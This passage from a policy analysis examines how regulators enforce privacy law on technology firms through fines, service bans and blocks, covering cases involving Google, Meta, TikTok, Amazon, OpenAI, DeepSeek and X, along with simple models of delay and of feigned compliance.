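Enforcement is faster in France, where an appeal goes straight to the highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, and does not by itself suspend the fine. The French DPA fined Google 50 million euros in January 2019, before the Irish DPC had become Google's lead authority, and the Conseil d'État upheld the fine 17 months later. The case took about two years from complaints to final judgment. The company and the EU market are the same, so leverage can't explain the difference in speed.

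### Google's location data

On September 21, 2026, the DPC fined Google's Irish company 403 million euros over location data. Data Protection Commission (2026) gives the history. Consumer organisations from several countries, among them the European federation BEUC, complained about how Google tracked people's whereabouts, and the DPC opened an inquiry in February 2020. It looked at three features between May 25, 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and February 4, 2020:

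- Web & App Activity, an account setting that records what people do on Google's sites and apps, which can include where they were
- Location History, an opt-in service that keeps a private map of the user's movements
- Location Accuracy, an Android function that improves on the phone's GPS signal

The DPC found that Google had processed location data unlawfully and unfairly in the first two features and had kept data from Web & App Activity and Location History for too long. Google had also failed to explain all three features properly, and couldn't show that Location Accuracy complied. The DPC gave it six months to fix the processing.

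The decision came six years and seven months after the inquiry opened, a longer wait than for any of the ten numbered entries in the DPC's list. In *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch* ("Only 400 million fine for Google's years of lawbreaking"), Rudl (2026) calls Ireland a bottleneck and puts the wait at almost a decade, a slight overstatement because the earliest complaints date from 2018. Google had already changed several practices by the time of the decision, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026), so there may be little left for the six-month order to correct.

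Google has since challenged the fine in court, The Irish Times reported on November 9 in *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026). The challenge stops collection of the fine.

How much is such a delay worth? A sum *F* that a firm pays *t* years late, when it can earn a yearly return *r* on the money in the meantime, costs it

*F* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

in today's terms. With *F* = 403 million euros, *r* = 5% and *t* = 6, the cost is 403 / 1.34, or about 301 million. Six years of delay save the firm about 102 million euros, a quarter of the fine. If the appeal takes another four years, the cost falls to about 247 million. At a return of 10%, which a successful technology company might well earn, six years are enough to bring it down to about 227 million.

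This assumes that no interest accrues in the meantime. It also ignores the fact that the maximum fine rises with turnover, which works in the regulator's favour. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about 162 billion dollars in 2019 and about 400 billion in 2025, so the DPC's delay more than doubled the maximum fine it could impose. It is unclear whether the higher maximum led the DPC to set a larger fine, because it had not published its full decision when it announced the fine.

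Delay also changes the result of the earlier model. The platform in the table complied because compliance cost it 30 and the expected fine was 50. At a 5% discount rate, that expected fine is worth 30.7 today if the platform expects to pay in ten years, and 29.2 if it expects to pay in eleven. With an eleven-year delay, defying the DPA is therefore cheaper than complying, even though the chance of eventually paying is the same.

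### Meta, TikTok, Amazon and OpenAI

In May 2023 the DPC fined Meta 1.2 billion euros for sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection, the largest fine any DPA has imposed. The DPC listed it as pending appeal in April 2026. The decision also required Meta to suspend the transfers within about five months, but in July 2023 the EU and the United States adopted a new legal framework for transfers. Meta moved to that framework, and the transfers never stopped.

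TikTok has got further through the courts. In June 2026, nearly five years into the case, the High Court upheld the DPC's finding that TikTok had broken the law, along with the 530 million euro fine. But The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* reports that the court sent the order to suspend transfers back to the DPC to reconsider. According to Euronext's *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data transfer ban after court ruling*, the DPC's chair, Des Hogan, said the court thought the regulator hadn't made clear how it had considered some of TikTok's submissions.

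Luxembourg's data-protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon 746 million euros in July 2021 for behavioural advertising without a valid legal basis. A lower court upheld the decision in full in March 2025. On March 12, 2026, the Administrative Court annulled the fine, although it agreed that Amazon had broken the law on most of the disputed points.

PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026) traces the result chiefly to two steps the CNPD skipped. A regulator may fine a firm only if the firm acted intentionally or negligently, but the CNPD had accepted Amazon's good faith and fined it anyway. A regulator must also consider whether a fine is the right measure, rather than a reprimand or an order, but the CNPD had treated fines as the rule. The EU's Court of Justice didn't spell out the negligence requirement until December 2023, more than two years after the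 CNPD's decision. The requirement still applied, because the Court's interpretations establish what a law has meant from the start.

The CNPD must now decide again whether to fine Amazon, and how much. The requirement to consider negligence also applies to every Irish decision from before December 2023, and those decisions account for about 2.8 billion euros of the fines under appeal. The DPC may well have dealt with negligence properly in them. If it didn't, Ireland will never collect some of that money, however much leverage it has.

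OpenAI's case depended on which regulator could act. In November 2024 Italy's DPA, the Garante, fined the company 15 million euros over ChatGPT for breaches that included training its models on personal data without a legal basis and lacking age checks. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's DPC formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches from before then.

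The Court of Rome disagreed and annulled the decision on March 18, 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that once a firm gains a main or single establishment in the EU, any case without a final decision passes to the DPA of that country, whether or not the breach has ended. The Garante should therefore have sent its file to the DPC in Dublin, as other authorities had done. The court didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the DPC can take up that question.

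The fine on OpenAI was small, but it was the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe against generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI's Irish subsidiary gave the DPC assets it could seize, but it also let the company deal with one regulator instead of many possible ones, so a local office may not make a firm easier to punish. PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed* argues that the system encourages firms to set up in Ireland. That seems fair, though firms also choose Dublin for tax reasons.

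### How the EU secures a competition fine

European competition cases are also slow. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law itself, fined Google 4.34 billion euros in July 2018 over conditions it set for Android phone makers. The EU's General Court reduced the fine to about 4.1 billion in 2022. The Court of Justice rejected Google's last appeal on July 2, 2026, nearly eight years after the Commission's decision, according to Euronews' *EU Court of Justice rejects Google's appeal against record €4.1 billion fine* (2026).

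The Commission, however, can secure its money without waiting eight years. An appeal to the EU courts doesn't suspend a Commission decision. Under the EU's Financial Regulation, a firm that appeals must either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee by the payment deadline, normally three months after it receives the decision. The Commission holds a provisional payment and returns it with interest if the firm wins. With a guarantee, the firm keeps its cash, a bank promises to pay if the appeal fails, and interest runs at the European Central Bank's main rate in the month of the decision plus 1.5 percentage points.

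Google chose to provide guarantees instead of paying immediately. The central bank's main rate was zero in July 2018, so Google's interest came to 1.5% a year, or about 62 million euros. Over eight years that adds roughly 12% to the fine, while money invested at 5% grows by almost 48%, so waiting was still profitable. A guarantee removes nearly all the risk that the firm won't pay, but the firm can still profit from delay unless the interest rate on the fine is high enough.

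Ireland could copy this rule, since the GDPR leaves such procedure largely to national law. The DPC is confident that it will eventually collect its fines, so interest would help it more than the guarantee would. But regulators make mistakes. A similar rule in Luxembourg could have tied up 746 million euros of Amazon's money for more than four years because of a decision that the court then annulled. That risk seems tolerable for a company of Amazon's size if the state has to return the money with interest. It would be much harder on a small company, so a legislator could reasonably apply the rule only to fines above some amount.

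### Whether the orders matter more than the fines

TechRadar's *Google will pay off its new €403M GDPR fine* (2026) reports Proton's estimate that Google could cover the fine in 55 hours. Proton sells private email and competes with Google. Its estimate implies an income of about 64 billion euros a year, far below Google's revenue, so Proton presumably counted spare cash. These popular comparisons don't show whether a fine deters. A firm deciding whether to break the law should compare the expected fine with what it would gain, and a rich firm has no more reason than a poor one to waste 403 million euros.

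Google's gain from the breach is hard to estimate. It includes only what Google earned beyond what it would have earned by asking properly for consent, and many users would have agreed. Alphabet's revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa was about 50 billion dollars in 2019, and the fine comes to roughly half a percent of its revenue there during the twenty months that the DPC examined. If unlawful tracking raised Google's sales in the region by more than that, the breach may have paid for itself even before any saving from delay.

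The orders that come with fines can cost firms far more than the fines themselves. In *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025), TikTok told the Irish High Court that suspending transfers to China would require "billions of euros expenditure". TikTok had a strong reason to exaggerate, since it was asking the judge to pause the order, but even a tenth of 2 billion euros would be 200 million, which is comparable to a large fine. The order is the part of the case where market leverage matters most, since it has force only because TikTok wants to keep its 159 million monthly users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

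A firm can freeze a fine just by appealing, but it has to ask a court to pause an order. TikTok got such a pause in November 2025. According to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, the judge considered the risk to users limited and temporary and the damage to TikTok nearly impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026. In *Raising the bar*, the law firm Matheson takes the Supreme Court's ruling to mean that a firm must show a strong case before it gets a pause, which would make pauses harder to win in future.

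Some of the best evidence that orders can change a firm's conduct comes from Meta's advertising business. In December 2022 the DPC fined Meta 390 million euros and ordered it to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for behavioural advertising. Meta switched to another basis, "legitimate interests", in April 2023. Norway's DPA objected to this basis too and took the matter to the EDPB, which in October 2023 required the DPC to ban the use of both across the European Economic Area. Within weeks Meta was offering Europeans a choice between paying for a subscription and consenting to personalised advertising. The General Court of the European Union upheld the EDPB's decision on December 9, 2026 (*Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). Meta had changed its legal basis twice in a year, while the 390 million euro fine was still under appeal in April 2026.

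The CNPD makes the same argument about Amazon. CNPD (2026) says that its "main regulatory action" succeeded because Amazon had complied with its order before the final hearing and now asks users for consent. The CNPD has an interest in saying this, having just lost 746 million euros. A judge had suspended the order in December 2021, so Amazon didn't immediately have to comply when it changed its practices. In 2023 the Court of Justice also ruled, in a case about Meta, that a social network couldn't normally justify personalised advertising without consent, and Amazon's lawyers would have noticed that ruling whatever the CNPD did. The order probably helped, but it's hard to say how much.

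The CNPD had also set a further penalty of 746,000 euros for each day that Amazon failed to comply with its order, or about 272 million euros a year. Unlike an ordinary fine, a daily penalty makes waiting expensive, but the judge's suspension in December 2021 allowed Amazon to wait without paying it.

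## Suspending or blocking the service

Market-access penalties restrict or end a firm's ability to serve a market, or threaten to. They rely on the users and income a firm loses from the first day it has to shut down its service in a country. A firm that appeals a fine, by contrast, can usually keep operating and earning until the courts have finished.

Suspending or blocking a service normally begins with an order to the firm. If the firm refuses, someone else must cut off the service, and few DPAs can force anyone else to do so.

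### Who has to obey

Under the GDPR, a regulator's first step is to ban processing, which Article 58(2)(f) allows. In practice the firm has to withdraw its service from the country, usually by geoblocking, which turns away visitors whose internet addresses belong to that country. In Italy, ignoring the order can bring criminal prosecution as well as a fine, though neither has much effect on a company with no staff or money in Europe.

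Apple and Google can also remove an app from a single country's store, and both have European companies that European courts can reach. But a DPA's powers apply to whoever processes the data, and an app store doesn't process people's conversations with a chatbot. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries, offers two other routes. Article 9 covers orders to platforms to remove illegal content, but a court or authority can issue one only if another law gives it the power. Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, and the platform must review the notice but may decide not to act. Refusing carries some risk, because the platform can lose its legal immunity for the content if the notice makes the illegality plain without detailed legal analysis.

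Internet providers can block an entire service, including its website, by refusing to translate its domain name into a network address or by dropping traffic to that address. They generally do this only under a court order or a specific law. Italian law requires them to block pirated football streams and illegal betting sites, but when the Garante first wanted a block in 2025, no Italian law required one for privacy breaches. In Brazil a judge can order a block, and the telecoms regulator, Anatel, passes the order to the providers.

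Courts can also order banks to freeze a firm's money or hand it over, as they can with any debtor. Laws that let courts cut off a firm's future payments are rarer. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can ask a court to have an offending site blocked or to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving it. Parliament gave Ofcom those powers for online safety, and the ICO can't use them to enforce data-protection law.

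The table lists seven attempts since 2023 to suspend or block a service. Days are counted from the order or its closest equivalent. The X case concerned court orders about content, and the TikTok case concerned a national-security law.

| Case | Order | Legal basis | Days until the firm acted | What the firm changed | What it didn't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Stop processing Italians' data (March 30, 2023) | GDPR Art. 58(2)(f), urgent procedure | 1 to withdraw, 29 to return with changes | Privacy notice, objection form, age question | No agreed media campaign, no reliable correction of errors |
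| Meta's AI training, Brazil | Stop training on Brazilians' data (July 2, 2024) | Preventive measure under the LGPD | About 15; ban lifted after 59 | Notices to users, easier refusal | Training resumed for adults who didn't object |
| X, Brazil | Nationwide block (August 30, 2024) | Supreme Court order | About 21; block lifted after 39 | Blocked accounts, named a representative, paid fines | No demand left open |
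| DeepSeek, South Korea | Suspend downloads (February 2025), then correct faults (April 24) | Recommendations under the privacy act | 4 after the April findings | Korean privacy policy, choice over transfers | Followed the recommendations only in part |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Stop processing Italians' data (January 30, 2025) | GDPR Art. 58(2)(f) | Removed its app a day before the order | Nothing further | Website and installed apps kept working |
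| DeepSeek, Berlin | Withdraw the app or fix transfers (May 6, 2025) | GDPR Art. 46(1), then DSA Art. 16 | No action in the 52 days before Berlin turned to Apple and Google | Nothing | Transfers to China |
| TikTok, United States | Sell the American business or face a ban (April 24, 2024) | Act of Congress | 638 | Ownership | ByteDance kept 19.9% |

### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a software fault in ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, learned of the fault from the press, and on March 30 its president issued an urgent order against OpenAI. The order also covered the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers,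 and the absence of any age check. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the legal journal IRIS Merlin, and OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

The Garante could act alone because OpenAI did not yet have a recognised establishment in Ireland. Negotiations moved quickly. OpenAI wrote on April 3, and its managers met the Garante by video on April 5. On April 11 the Garante set nine conditions, listed in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the ban if OpenAI met the first seven by April 30, and OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had.

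OpenAI had published an account of how it trains on personal data and given Europeans a form for objecting or asking for erasure. It had also changed its legal basis for training from its contract with users to "legitimate interests". New users had to enter a date of birth, but a child could get in by entering a false one, because the Garante had asked only for a declared age at this stage.

OpenAI did less well on the conditions that fell due after ChatGPT was back. The eighth required a plan for real age checks, and in September OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, to carry them out. The ninth required an information campaign in the Italian media, with contents agreed in advance with the Garante. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that on May 15 OpenAI offered a newspaper interview with its technology chief and notices in two dailies, without having agreed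 any of it. The Garante objected three days later, and correspondence continued through June. The Garante eventually included the missing campaign among the grounds for its fine, but it never restored the ban. A regulator that wants all of its conditions met would do better to make sure they are met before it lets the service return.

None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to delete or retrain its models. OpenAI made real changes that reached users well beyond Italy, but they were much less burdensome than what a strict reading of the Garante's complaint about training data might have required.

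### Meta's AI training in Brazil

In mid-2024 Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train generative AI on what Brazilians posted on its platforms. On July 2 Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend the policy and the training. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* puts the fine for noncompliance at 50,000 reais a day, about 9,000 dollars. The law firm Campos Thomaz (2024) notes that Meta had to file an amended policy and a signed declaration that it had stopped.

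The ban covered only one use of data, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp remained available throughout. On July 10 the ANPD refused to reconsider but gave Meta five more working days. In mid-July Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil, including one that made stickers for WhatsApp, much as it had removed news in Canada while keeping its other services.

The ANPD lifted the ban on August 30, after approving a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, explain the training more precisely, and let people refuse. It also had to exclude the data of under-18s for the time being. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* covers the three rounds of decisions, from suspension to action plan. Meta was allowed to do most of what it had intended, on the same legal basis but with better notice.

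The daily fine can't have persuaded Meta, because over all 59 days it would have come to less than 3 million reais, or about half a million dollars. The company stood to lose much more if it couldn't launch AI products in a country where Facebook alone has about 100 million users. So this case does fit the leverage explanation, although Meta risked only one part of its Brazilian business.

Ronaldo Lemos of the Institute of Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro thought the ANPD had set a bad example. He told Fortune (2024) that Meta was punished for being the only big technology company to announce its plans clearly beforehand, and that others would now disclose less. He has a point, because an urgent ban is easiest to impose on a practice that the firm itself has described in writing.

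### X and Starlink in Brazil

Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X, Elon Musk's social network, to suspend accounts that he considered a threat to democratic institutions. Musk refused, and X closed its Brazilian office and stopped naming a legal representative. On August 30, 2024, Moraes had X blocked across the country, and a panel of judges upheld the block on September 2 (Currence, 2024). Moraes also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who got around the block.

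X's bank accounts in Brazil did not hold enough to cover what it owed, so the court also froze the accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In September banks transferred 18.35 million reais, about 3.3 million dollars, to the state. Al Jazeera's *Brazil top court unfreezes bank accounts of X, Starlink after $3m transfer* reports that 7.2 million reais came from X and almost 11 million from Starlink.

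Moraes treated X and Starlink as a single economic group, although Starlink had not disobeyed the orders to X. Musk owned about 40% of SpaceX, according to Businessworld, so more than half of Starlink's loss fell indirectly on shareholders who had no say in how X was run. Companies don't ordinarily owe each other's debts just because they share a shareholder, and a regulator that did the same elsewhere should expect a lawsuit. If courts allowed it, though, regulators could reach the assets of every company that a firm's owner controls.

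The seizure did not make X comply. The seized money had already covered the fines owed by September 13, when Reuters' *Brazil top court lifts Starlink, X bank account freeze* (2024) reported that the block remained, and X held out for about another week. Brazil was its sixth-biggest market. By the end of September X had blocked the accounts and named a representative, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). Further fines had brought the total to 28.6 million reais, which X then paid into the wrong government account. JURIST's *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account* (2024) reported that the court made X wait until the money was transferred to the right one. Service resumed on October 8.

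Of the seven cases, this is the best evidence that a block can change the behaviour of a firm determined to resist, because Musk had publicly vowed not to comply. OpenAI and Meta were willing to negotiate from the start.

### DeepSeek in three countries

DeepSeek is a Chinese chatbot whose app spread around the world in January 2025. On January 28, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to the two companies behind it. They answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that the GDPR didn't apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian stores. On January 30, the Garante found that the app was gone but the website and existing accounts still worked. It ordered the companies to stop processing Italians' data immediately. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists violations that include storing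 data in China without the required safeguards, having an inadequate privacy policy available only in English, and having no representative in the EU.

DeepSeek's one concession therefore came before the order, in reply to a list of questions. According to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, the Garante then wrote to an association of internet providers, which doesn't include the biggest ones, to point out the offence. It didn't ask them to block DeepSeek because it had no legal basis for doing so, and they didn't block it. The Garante told Longo's newspaper that it can't enforce its measures if it can't block an unlawful service.

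Italy's ban on DeepSeek left the website and the installed apps working, so Cross-Border Data Forum seems too generous in counting it as a success that effectively excluded DeepSeek from the country.

South Korea did better with a weaker instrument. Its Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) only recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service, and DeepSeek stopped new downloads on the evening of February 15. Existing app users and website users could keep using the service, and Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reports that the PIPC could only urge them not to type in personal information. On April 24 the PIPC published its findings and told DeepSeek to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already transferred and publish a privacy policy in Korean. DeepSeek had ten days to accept. If it did, the recommendations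 would become the equivalent of a formal correction order and DeepSeek would have to report back within 60 days, as Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains.

Downloads resumed on April 28, 72 days after they stopped. By then DeepSeek had a Korean privacy policy that let users refuse some transfers abroad, though Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says the company accepted the recommendations only in part. The PIPC told reporters that DeepSeek was free to make that decision.

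Market size doesn't obviously explain why DeepSeek made changes for South Korea and none for Italy, since Italy has more people, though DeepSeek may have had more paying or more promising customers in South Korea. The regulators' terms also differed. The PIPC gave DeepSeek a list of changes and a way to return to the market, while the Garante's order was permanent and set no conditions for lifting it, unlike its order to OpenAI two years earlier. DeepSeek had also admitted in Seoul that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, whereas in Rome it denied that European law covered it. After that denial, a list of conditions might have achieved nothing, though the Garante could have tried one with little effort.

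The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek on May 6, 2025, to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these, and on June 27 the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should be judging complicated GDPR disputes, and warns that an app could be treated as illegal in one country and lawful in the next because of non-binding notices. Both objections are sound. The notice also puts little legal pressure on the stores. To decide whether a transfer to China is unlawful, a reviewer would have to examine what the Chinese state can do with the data and what safeguards DeepSeek has. A store doesn't have to carry out such detailed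 legal analysis to keep its immunity, so it risks little by leaving the app available.

### The forced sale of TikTok's American business

The American law on TikTok is the most severe market-access penalty of the seven, and it came from the country with the largest economy. President Biden signed it on April 24, 2024. It gave ByteDance, TikTok's Beijing-based owner, until January 19, 2025, to sell the American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving TikTok or face a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a store that kept carrying the app risked, in theory, $850 billion. The law's heaviest penalty applied to Apple, Google and Oracle, which gave them a strong reason to obey.

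The law set no rules on how firms handle personal data, but in upholding it on January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court relied on Congress's concern that China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans.

TikTok shut itself down on the evening of January 18, 2025, and came back the next day, when Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the ban. The app stores were slower to rely on his promise and did not restore TikTok until mid-February. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. ByteDance signed binding agreements in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and the deal closed on January 22, 2026, a day before the last extension ran out (Axios, *TikTok divestiture deal closes*, 2026).

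Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each hold 15% of TikTok's new US company. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the 20% the law allowed. A board of seven directors oversees the company (SiliconANGLE, *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done deal*, 2026). The sale needed approval from both the Chinese and US governments (Lawler, 2026).

TikTok's unwilling owner did sell, which is more than any DPA has achieved. But the sale took 638 days, the last 368 of them after the legal deadline. About 200 million Americans now use TikTok, and no president wants to take it from them. Unlike the regulator in the earlier leverage model, the American government had so much to lose that it waived its own law for a year, even though the US is the largest market in the world.

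A smaller country would find this hard to repeat. Apple, Google and Oracle are American companies and can't leave the United States. They do remove apps when other governments order it, but they, too, could bear the loss of a small market.

### Ways round a block

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server in another country, so that someone in Rome appears to be in Zurich. It gets around both geoblocking and the blocks that internet providers impose.

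The best measurements come from Italy's ChatGPT ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses daily data on Google searches and on the use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, to compare Italy with a weighted mix of other countries built to resemble it before the ban. The use of tools for getting round censorship rose significantly in Italy. The paper also tracks the output of more than 8,000 programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered.

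That pattern could reflect people either regaining access to ChatGPT or going back to working without it. The size of the fall is also doubtful. In a later paper covering more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the ban slowed experienced programmers on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

When Brazil blocked X, many people seem to have switched services instead of evading the block. Bluesky, a rival, gained more than two million users within about a week, most of them Brazilian. Switching is probably worse for a firm than evasion, because people who settle on a rival may never return. People who reach X through a VPN are still users, though hard to sell to Brazilian advertisers.

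The firm can also get round a block. In mid-September 2024 X moved its traffic to Cloudflare, a company whose servers carry many other websites, and Brazilians could open X again. Providers couldn't cut X off without cutting off the other sites. X said the restored access was inadvertent. Moraes fined it 5 million reais a day, Cloudflare separated X's traffic from the rest, and the block resumed.

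Removing an app from a store does not affect the copies already on people's phones, so it limits a firm's growth more than its current business. This is a serious gap for a DPA. The Koreans and Italians whose data worried regulators in early 2025 already had DeepSeek, and they kept sending it prompts.

Some products can also be copied. DeepSeek had published the model behind its chatbot in January 2025 for anyone to download, and several American companies offered their own copies, which an order to DeepSeek doesn't cover. This is a smaller problem for data protection when the model runs on someone's own computer, because it then sends nothing to China. But if the complaint is that the developer unlawfully trained the model on personal data, the downloaded copies have the same problem, and blocking the service doesn't fix it.

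### Harm to users, reversal in court and censorship

A block hurts the users it is supposed to protect. Brazilian judges blocked WhatsApp three times in 2015 and 2016 because it hadn't handed over messages for criminal investigations. Each time, a higher court lifted the block within about a day, finding it disproportionate to cut off a service with some 100 million users. Italy's ban on ChatGPT was never annulled, but OpenAI didn't challenge it in court. OpenAI's successful appeal in 2026 was against the later fine.

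Internet providers can also block the wrong sites. Italy's Piracy Shield, a system for blocking illegal football streams within minutes, cut off part of Google Drive for several hours in October 2024. In a June 2026 article for Techdirt, Glyn Moody cites academic research on the system's economic, technical and operational harms and argues that it is neither well designed nor well run. The Garante was asking for a similar power, so it would need a better procedure.

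Another concern is how governments use such powers. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021, days after Twitter had deleted a post by the president. The West African regional court later held the ban unlawful. Russia used data-protection law to block LinkedIn in November 2016, for not storing Russians' data in Russia. The regulator behind the block, Roskomnadzor, is both the country's DPA and its chief internet censor. The storage requirement was a genuine rule of Russian data-protection law, but it also gave the security services easy access to the data.

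Musk called the block on X censorship as well. A panel of judges confirmed it, a safeguard Nigerians never got. But a single judge issued the original orders, ruled that X had disobeyed them and set the fines. A DPA that wants a blocking power would be wise to ask for one that only a court can use, on the DPA's application, and only after the firm has had a chance to comply. This would make blocking slower, perhaps by weeks.

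### How much faster than fines?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT 39 days after the data breach that prompted the Garante's case, whereas Ireland's DPC typically needs about three years to decide a fine. The Garante did not fine OpenAI over the same events until November 2024, and a court later overturned that decision. The suspension and the fine involved the same regulator, firm and facts, so this is about as clean a comparison of the two penalties as one can find.

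The Garante could move in ten days because it issued a provisional order and left the full investigation for later, but a DPA can also act provisionally without shutting anything down. Cross-Border Data Forum describes two Irish examples. In June 2024, after talks with the DPC, Meta agreed to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year. That August the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X's use of European posts to train its chatbot Grok. X gave up the practice, and the case ended in September. Neither firm lost access to any users. Much of the speed, then, comes from acting before the final decision, when the firm has a new product it wants to launch, rather than from blocking.

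The firms that acted fastest had also been asked to do the least. OpenAI and Meta spent a few weeks adding notices, forms and opt-outs, while the sale of TikTok's American business took longer than many fines did.

### How far seven cases can be generalised

The ChatGPT ban would be hard to repeat, even in Italy. The DPC now leads on OpenAI's cross-border cases, so Article 66 of the GDPR allows other DPAs only urgent measures that expire within three months. In January 2026, when Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, the Garante issued a warning and said it was working with the Irish DPC (Reuters, *Italy's privacy watchdog warns Grok over deepfake AI content*, 2026). A ban like the one in 2023 is now mostly available against firms with no base in the EU, such as DeepSeek, and these firms care least about being banned.

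The cases are also famous partly because the firms are. The Garante adopted 506 corrective and punitive measures in 2025, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), and very few reached the foreign press. One of the more obscure was an urgent order of October 1, 2025, against a British Virgin Islands company whose website, ClothOff, generates fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) describes the order, which is the same kind that OpenAI obeyed within a day. The Garante's annual report mentions it but does not record whether the company complied. In 2026 the Garante was still seeking the power to block such sites, according to *The Digital Kill Switch* (2026), a post on the company blog of Beeble. As of December 4, 2026, nine in ten "nudify" sites were still open despite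 a new EU ban, according to Cavalli's *Stretta Ue ai siti che denudano, ma il divieto nasce zoppo* ("EU crackdown on sites that undress people, but the ban is born lame", 2026).

A sample that included more firms like that one would make blocking look much less effective. It might also contain more firms like LinkedIn, which had an established business in Russia and a clear condition for getting it back, but gave up the market rather than move the data.

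## Checking whether the firm has complied

If a firm stays in a country and announces that it has changed how it handles data, the regulator has to find out what happens on servers it can't see, often in another country. A withdrawal is easier to confirm, because anyone in the country can try to open the app.

Paying a fine doesn't show that a firm has complied, because the fine punishes past conduct. Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 5 billion dollars in a privacy settlement that took effect in 2020. In November 2026 a lawyer for Meta was still arguing before a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, had authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

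Promises are even weaker evidence of compliance, as Facebook found when it relied on them. In December 2015 it learned that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on its users through a personality quiz. Facebook demanded deletion and accepted written certificates that the data were gone, but in March 2018 newspapers reported that copies had survived. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that a New Mexico judge has since ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its own data practices, including after that scandal.

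### What pretending is worth

The earlier model gave a firm three choices: comply, defy the regulator or leave. A fourth is to announce compliance, change little and hope that nobody notices. Let *c* be the cost of looking compliant and *d* the chance that the regulator finds out. The firm does better by pretending than by complying when

*C* − *c* > *d* × *p* × min(*F*, *A* + *V*)

For the invented platform, real compliance cost 30 and the expected fine was 50. If looking compliant costs 5, pretending saves the firm 25, which is worthwhile unless the regulator has at least a 50% chance of finding out. That is hard to achieve when the conduct takes place on the firm's own machines.

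A threat to the firm's market access means that a lower chance of detection is enough to deter it. Suppose discovery also brings a 10% chance of a shutdown that would cost the platform its 2,000. The expected loss on discovery rises from 50 to 250, so the regulator needs only a 10% chance of finding out. Market leverage can therefore make up for weak inspection to some extent, but it has little effect if *d* is close to zero.

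### What a regulator can inspect

The GDPR requires firms to demonstrate that they comply, so a DPA usually starts with documents. The most useful tend to be those the firm wrote for some other purpose. In the TikTok case, the DPC relied on the company's own assessment that parts of Chinese law fell short of EU standards.

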